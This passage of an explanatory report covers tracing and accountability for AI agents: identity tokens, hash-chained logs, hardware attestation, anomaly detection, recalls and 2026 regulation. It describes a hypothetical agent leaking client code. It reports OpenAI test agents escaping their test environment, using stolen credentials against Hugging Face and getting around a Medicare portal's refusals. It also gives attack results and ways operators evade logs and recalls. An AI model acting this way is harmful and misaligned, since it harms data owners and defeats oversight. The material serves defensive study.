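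Designers can stop the trade in two main ways, by making identities non-transferable or by restarting the record on transfer.

| Design | What a buyer gets | Cost to honest operators | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable token with its record, as in ERC-8004 | The whole record | None from the transfer itself | Nothing to get around |
| Non-transferable token | No token | A company that takes over an agent can't take over its name | Sell the account's key, or the company that holds it |
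| Record that restarts on transfer | A name without a record | Moving the agent to a safer account erases its record | Sell control without transferring the token |

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* blocks every transfer and ties each agent's number permanently to one account. RNWY offers a milder version, a second token that can't leave its account. When an owner sells an agent's ERC-8004 token, the RNWY token stays behind, so customers can see that the owner has changed.

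A non-transferable token prevents the simple sale of a good record, but an operator can still abandon a bad one by opening another account and getting another token. RNWY is mistaken in presenting such tokens as the unreplaceable names that Friedman and Resnick called for, because a once-in-a-lifetime identifier depends on a check that nobody receives two.

Customers can apply the restart rule themselves by counting only the ratings an agent has received since its token was last transferred, because the registry's transfers are public. However, ERC-8217, another Ethereum proposal, would let an operator bind an agent's identity to a different token. Whoever bought that token would control the agent, but the ownership record in ERC-8004 would not change, so a customer who watched only that registry would miss the sale.

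The rule also needs an exception for failures. Otherwise Beta's operator could erase every bad rating by transferring the token to a second account of its own. It would be safer to reset only the count of successes, and to keep counting the failures until the new owner shows that it is independent of the old one.

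## Detecting misbehaviour and finding who is responsible

Suppose the firm hires Beta, and on the third day of the audit Beta sends the unreleased code to an outside server. A month later a thief uses a flaw in that code to take the $10 million. To recover anything, the firm has to trace the leak to a person or company. It also has to find out whether other agents would do the same, so that it can protect others.

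### From an action to a person

Attribution means establishing which agent performed an action and who operated it. An investigator usually has to connect several pieces of evidence, each with its own kind of proof:

| Link | What proves it | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Action to log entry | An entry made at the time, ideally by both sides | Nobody logged the action, or someone altered the log |
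| Log entry to key | The signature on the entry | A thief copied the key |
| Key to instance | A certificate or record that assigns the key to one instance | Several instances share the key |
| Instance to code hash | A hardware report that contains the key | The report is forged, or the hash leaves out the part that mattered |
| Code hash to operator | A registration or hosting contract for the agent that ran the code | Many operators run the same code, or the agent has changed hands |
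| Operator to legal person | An identity check or a company register | Someone borrowed an identity or used a shell company |

In the example, the investigator starts with an entry for an upload at 14:02. The entry's signature identifies a key, and the operator's records show which of Beta's forty running instances held that key. A hardware report gives the program's hash, the registration identifies the operator, and a company register lists the operator's directors.

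If each of the six links holds 95% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain holds about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). A second route to the operator makes tracing more reliable. The payment for the audit may lead to the operator even if the key doesn't, and a certificate can tie a key to a company without any code hash. The hash is mainly useful for finding out what went wrong and which other agents have the same fault.

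Delegation can also make it harder to trace an action to the agent responsible. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls every handover from one agent to another a potential accountability gap. If Beta gave part of the audit to a subagent that used Beta's key, the log would identify Beta either way, and the investigator couldn't tell which of the two sent the file.

### Logs that expose tampering

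An operator that can edit its log without detection can remove the upload. A hash-chained log makes this harder by linking its entries as a blockchain links its blocks. If *e_i* is the content of entry *i*, the logging program computes

$$h_i = H(e_i \parallel h_{i-1}) \qquad \sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, h_i)$$

and stores both with the entry. Suppose the log has 100 entries and the upload is entry 57. If the operator deletes or changes it, the hash stored in entry 58 no longer fits, and anyone who checks the log can see where the break is.

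*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, which compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved values, also keeps such a log. Each entry contains the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the instructions the tool received. In a short test, the log check caught forged signatures and changes to each of these fields, but it didn't catch the deletion of the latest entries, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. If Beta's upload were the last entry, Beta's operator could delete it without being detected.

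Anyone with the signing key can also write a whole new log with valid hashes and signatures. The operator normally has that key and has the strongest motive to rewrite the log. In ATI, the same key signs the agents' certificates, so a thief who copied it could forge both the log and the certificates.

Both problems become smaller if the operator regularly records the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere it doesn't control, such as with the customer or on a public blockchain. If it does this every ten minutes, it can later rewrite only the entries made since the last record. It can still choose never to log an action. The best check on that is a second log kept by whoever received the action, but a recipient who is an accomplice won't provide one.

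ATI's log stores hashes of the instructions so that auditors don't see private data. Hashing gives weak protection when there are few possible instructions. If an instruction is a standard phrase containing the name of one of 30,000 students, anyone with the list of names can hash the phrase with each name and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each instruction before hashing it would prevent this.

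### Evidence from below the log

Even a complete log is the operator's own account, a problem that *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* sums up as "the witness is also the suspect". The paper starts from an action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it, which inputs and tools it used, and the result. If Beta's operator has secretly swapped the model, the package can be well formed and still describe the wrong agent.

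The proposal, from the summer of 2026, joins this package to remote attestation:

1. The machine measures its software, including the model, into protected registers.
2. The agent finishes an action and hashes the outcome recorded in the package.
3. The hardware signs the register values together with this hash and a fresh nonce from the checker.
4. The checker compares the registers with the approved values, and the outcome in the package with the signed hash.

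The result is two verdicts, one on the action (Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate) and one on the platform (Attested, Contested or Expired). If Beta audited the code on the firm's orders but with a different model, the action is Authorised and the platform is Contested. A reviewer who read only the package would have found nothing wrong.

In a small test, the checker accepted a good report, marked one with a changed model measurement as Contested and marked a replayed one as Expired. It also rejected a package whose outcome had changed after signing. But the test used a software emulation of the security chip, an invented package and a made-up value in place of a real model's measurement. It shows that the steps work together and provides no evidence about attacks on real hardware.

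An investigator who arrives a month after the leak can't supply a nonce for the third day of the audit, so the customer or an independent service has to supply nonces while the agent works. A trusted clock could replace them. The hardware signature in the test also covered only the outcome, so the signed hash would need to include other fields, such as the name of the person who approved the action.

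### Noticing that something is wrong

Good evidence helps only if somebody looks at it. There are three main signs that an agent is misbehaving.

Checking whether an agent's hash still matches the approved one takes almost no time and can be done before the agent acts. A mismatch can reveal a swapped model even when the new model's answers are so polite and competent that the swap would be hard to notice from them. But the hash also changes after every legitimate update, and it stays the same when a malicious file causes the approved program to misbehave.

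**A record that changes suddenly.** Suppose a marketplace raises an alarm when an auditor fails at least four of its last ten jobs. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of an alarm is

$$P = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{10}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

The rule has a 1.3% chance of flagging an auditor that has always failed 10% of its jobs. If the auditor's failure rate jumps to 40%, the chance of flagging it is 62% after ten jobs at the new rate. The rule therefore misses many bad auditors at first, and a marketplace with 10,000 healthy agents would still get about 128 false alarms for every ten jobs each agent does.

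Activity logs usually give faster signals than ratings, because an agent may make thousands of requests during one job. A sudden burst of requests for other people's passwords can raise an alarm within minutes. Comparing the time the behaviour changed with the agent's version history can help find the cause. If failures began with a new hash, the update is the most likely cause. If the hash stayed the same, the investigator should look at the agent's inputs, its stored notes and any models or tools that other companies run for it.

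**Actions outside the delegated authority.** If the firm's delegation credential only allows Beta to read one folder and return a report, a monitor can flag the upload to an unknown server without knowing why Beta made it. The monitor can't flag harm done through permitted actions, such as leaving a serious flaw out of the report. Broad permissions therefore make misbehaviour harder to detect and increase the damage it can do.

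### What a simulation found

ATI's designers, Nguyen and Husain, tested several of these checks in a simulated group of eight universities, each with five agents for offices such as admissions and financial aid. For the attack tests, they used two of the universities and tried 14 attacks on five language models, with five wordings and three repetitions of each. A panel of five models judged whether each attempt had been stopped.

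| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped model | 0% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Order from another university to change records | 15% | 71% |
| Repeat of an approval already used | 15% | 75% |
| Instructions hidden in a document | 51% | 52% |
| Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

Over all 14 attacks, the average rose from 43% to 84%. The 84% figure depends heavily on which attacks the designers included, because eight attacks reached 100% and most of those were cases a specific check was built to catch. For the other six, the average rose from 42% to 63%.

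Each rule on authority worked only when the agent made the exact call it covered. For example, the rule against repeated approvals looked for a transaction number, which some models left out. When an agent requests private data from two offices, ATI only raises a flag, because honest requests can look exactly the same as dishonest ones. A person would have to review both.

Normal tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and the checks took about 0.17 milliseconds per request. Without protection, the results depended mostly on the model. Hidden instructions failed 93% of the time against one model and never failed against two others, so testing only one model could have been badly misleading.

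The paper lists many of its limits. Everything ran in one process on one machine, and ATI relied on the host's own report of what it was running, so an attacker who controlled the host could falsify that report. Four of the five judges were also models under test. For three attacks, the designers measured only some of the settings and inferred the rest. Results for attacks that no check addressed still moved by 10 to 25 points, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

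### Recalling a faulty agent

When a manufacturer finds a faulty part, the batch number lets it find every product that contains the part. A code hash can do the same for software. Suppose the investigator finds that Beta's program contains a hidden line that uploads customers' files. A recall could then work as follows:

1. The investigator takes the hash from Beta's hardware report and confirms the fault in a copy of the program.
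2. A body that relying parties trust publishes a signed notice with the hash, the fault and the corrected version.
3. Before each job, customers compare the hash in the agent's current report with the list of recalled hashes, and refuse a match.
4. Operators install the corrected version, whose different hash passes the check.

The notice covers every copy of the program, including those that other operators run under other names. An operator that keeps running the same program can't avoid the notice by registering again. But customers need a current hash for each agent, and the main fields of an ERC-8004 description file don't include one.

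One hash for the whole program can be too narrow. If two operators use the same faulty e-mail tool in different agents, their complete programs have different hashes. It's better for each agent to declare a set of hashes *C* for its components. If *F* is the set of recalled hashes, a customer refuses the agent when

$$C \cap F \neq \varnothing$$

This would have found every agent that declared version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp. A dishonest operator can evade a recall by changing a comment in the faulty component, which produces a new hash. Recall by hash therefore works best for accidental faults and for honest operators who didn't know a supplier had cheated them. Customers can make evasion harder by accepting only approved hashes instead of rejecting only recalled ones.

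A recall can also be too broad. If an attacker has hijacked one of Beta's forty audits, revoking that instance's key is enough, whereas recalling the model would stop thousands of unrelated agents. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a similar problem with access to models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after a report of a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

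Revocation takes effect only when relying parties learn of it. If they download the revocation list once a day, a revoked agent can keep finding customers for up to 24 hours. Certificates that expire after an hour shorten this delay without a list, but the agent stops working if the issuer is offline and can't renew its certificate. In ATI each organisation keeps its own list, and nobody has measured how long recovery from a stolen key would take.

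The operator or hosting company still has to switch off an agent that others refuse to deal with. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate channel into online services, so that a service can close that channel during an outbreak while people keep using the site. Nobody can reach every copy of a model whose weights are freely available. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that others can download and modify these models without oversight by the developer.

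### How long attribution took in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show how long these steps can take, even when the operator is a well-known company. Both involved agents that OpenAI was testing internally.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Main phase 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI found evidence of its role | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the affected party | 20 July | 10 September |
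| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, made the attack public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not name an operator. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in its systems led OpenAI to investigate its agents, but it did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

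OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by comparing their findings. OpenAI had recovered Hugging Face credentials from an outside account that its agents had used, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July and conceded that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner. It took until 29 July to find and shut down another version from the same family of models.

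The Medicare case took much longer. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the agent was looking up health spending for a test when it opened public and non-public files on a statistics portal of Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* adds that the agent got around the portal's refusals, and that OpenAI discovered this in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack.

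The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, in an e-mail to a publicly available address. That was 84 days after the intrusion and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of it, depending on the date in August. OpenAI attributed the delay after it learned of the access to the need to validate and investigate the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

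If every request had carried a signed agent identifier, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI, the operator, as soon as it noticed the attack, perhaps a week earlier. But the agents had left their test environment and were using other people's credentials, so they might well have sent their requests without the identifier. To prevent that, a gateway that the agents could neither control nor bypass would have to add it.

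In the Medicare case, an identifier would have helped only if someone at the portal had noticed the intrusion, and there is no report that anyone did before OpenAI's e-mail. Nor would it have shortened the time between OpenAI's discovery and that e-mail. Faster detection and a duty to notify would probably have saved more time. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI later began monitoring such tests in real time and was then able to alert the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours.

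### Why would a malicious agent register?

Agent identities can help services judge unregistered agents even if, as critics often object, criminals never register. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are malicious and none of them registers. If half of the honest agents register, about 2% of the unregistered agents are malicious. If 90% of the honest agents register, the share rises to about 9%, and a service has a better reason to restrict unregistered agents. While few honest agents are registered, this answer to the objection is weak, and strict rules would mostly hurt honest newcomers.

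Malicious operators may also register because an identity makes them look respectable. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Registration is useful against such operators only if someone verifies who they are and can penalise them for misconduct.

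The objection also matters less for accidents. OpenAI wasn't trying to hide from Hugging Face, and an operator that wants to repair damage its agent caused benefits from learning of it quickly. However, both intrusions happened during internal tests, and a register of agents offered to customers wouldn't normally list test agents. To cover such cases, a rule would have to apply to any agent that can reach the internet.

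### Exposing the people behind agents

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) worries that services could link an agent's activities to one another and to the person it works for. Agents can reveal more than web browsing does, because their instructions contain goals and limits. An airline might learn that a passenger has a certain medical condition, has little money and is flying to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

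Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and make it easier to publish someone's private details. If records of agents' identifiers leak, attackers can also pick out valuable agents to target and plant hostile instructions on the websites those agents visit most.

Often a service doesn't need the person's name. As Flanagan points out, an agent can show that it is authorised to do something without revealing who authorised it. It can use a different pseudonym with each service, while an intermediary keeps the link to a legal identity. The intermediary could encrypt the link so that three of five independent bodies have to cooperate to read it. This protects people better than a public register, but it slows attribution, and a government that controls three of the five bodies can read every link.

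Detection also becomes harder when an agent uses many pseudonyms. If Beta steals a little from each of fifty customers, each customer may miss the pattern. The intermediary could count complaints across all of Beta's pseudonyms and reveal the operator only after the count passes a limit. Competitors could then try to reach the limit with false complaints, so someone would have to check the complaints first.

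### Who bears the penalty?

A penalty deters misconduct only if it falls on someone who cares about the loss and could have prevented the act. Deleting a copy of Beta costs its operator almost nothing. A court can order the operator's company to pay, but a company with few assets can't pay much. If *q* is the chance that investigators trace the act and prove it, *D* the damages and *W* what the company owns, its expected loss is

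$$q \cdot \min(D, W)$$

With *D* = $10 million, *W* = $50,000 and *q* = 0.74, the expected loss is $37,000. Doubling the damages doesn't change this, because the company already can't pay them in full. A stake or compulsory insurance makes more money available for damages, and personal or criminal liability applies to the people behind the company. Insurance compensates victims better than it deters the operator, unless the insurer charges risky operators more or refuses to cover them.

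Finding the operator also doesn't settle who was at fault. Flanagan asks who is responsible if an agent exceeds its travel budget or reveals confidential information while doing a legitimate task. Evidence from the chain can help divide responsibility. Suspicion falls on the developer if every copy of a released program uploads files, and on the operator if only the operator's altered version does. A signed order for the upload would point to the customer. If a hostile document misled the agent, a court may have to decide whether the operator took reasonable precautions.

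Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* describes a system designed for the last link of the chain, the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI), which the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation proposes for agents. It connects an agent to a verified person in a verified organisation through a series of signed credentials, and shows the limits of the agent's authority. The firm could use a vLEI to identify which company to sue, but not to find out whether that company has $10 million.

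### Rules and standards at the end of 2026

Technical standards for tracing agents were still unfinished at the end of 2026. In November, two groups held a joint session at the 127th meeting of the IETF, the internet standards body. One is responsible for OAuth, a standard for granting programs limited access to accounts, and the other for WIMSE, which deals with the identities of running software. According to Flanagan, they discussed how existing identifiers don't clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it. If an agent starts a subagent, it isn't clear which of them the identifier should name.

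The meeting also included a "Birds of a Feather" session called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). IETF participants use these sessions to discuss a topic before deciding whether to form a working group on it. The formats that *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* uses for its platform verdicts were also still drafts when the paper appeared.

Other bodies had started work too. Biometric Update reports that in July the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a group on trust and identity for people and agents, with the backing of 54 governments. The union's security group went from eight projects on agents to 25 in a year. In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked companies how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

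Binding law was patchier. The European Union and California imposed duties on developers of the most capable models, while the US federal process was voluntary. Kurtz and Krawiecka expected the EU's main rules for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Some older laws already apply. Organisations in Spain must report personal data breaches whatever the cause, so the country's data protection agency received its first notification of a breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent.

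Australia set up a taskforce to examine whether the Medicare intrusion broke the law and whether the law suits such incidents. OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it would support mandatory disclosure of incidents.

Standards bodies can specify what evidence an agent must leave, but only governments can require operators to keep it and punish those that don't. There was no international agreement on who should enforce such requirements. In September, 22 leaders called for independent testing of the most capable models and for governments to share reports of serious incidents, but the United States and China did not sign. Singapore proposed a UN convention five days later, and the UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December.
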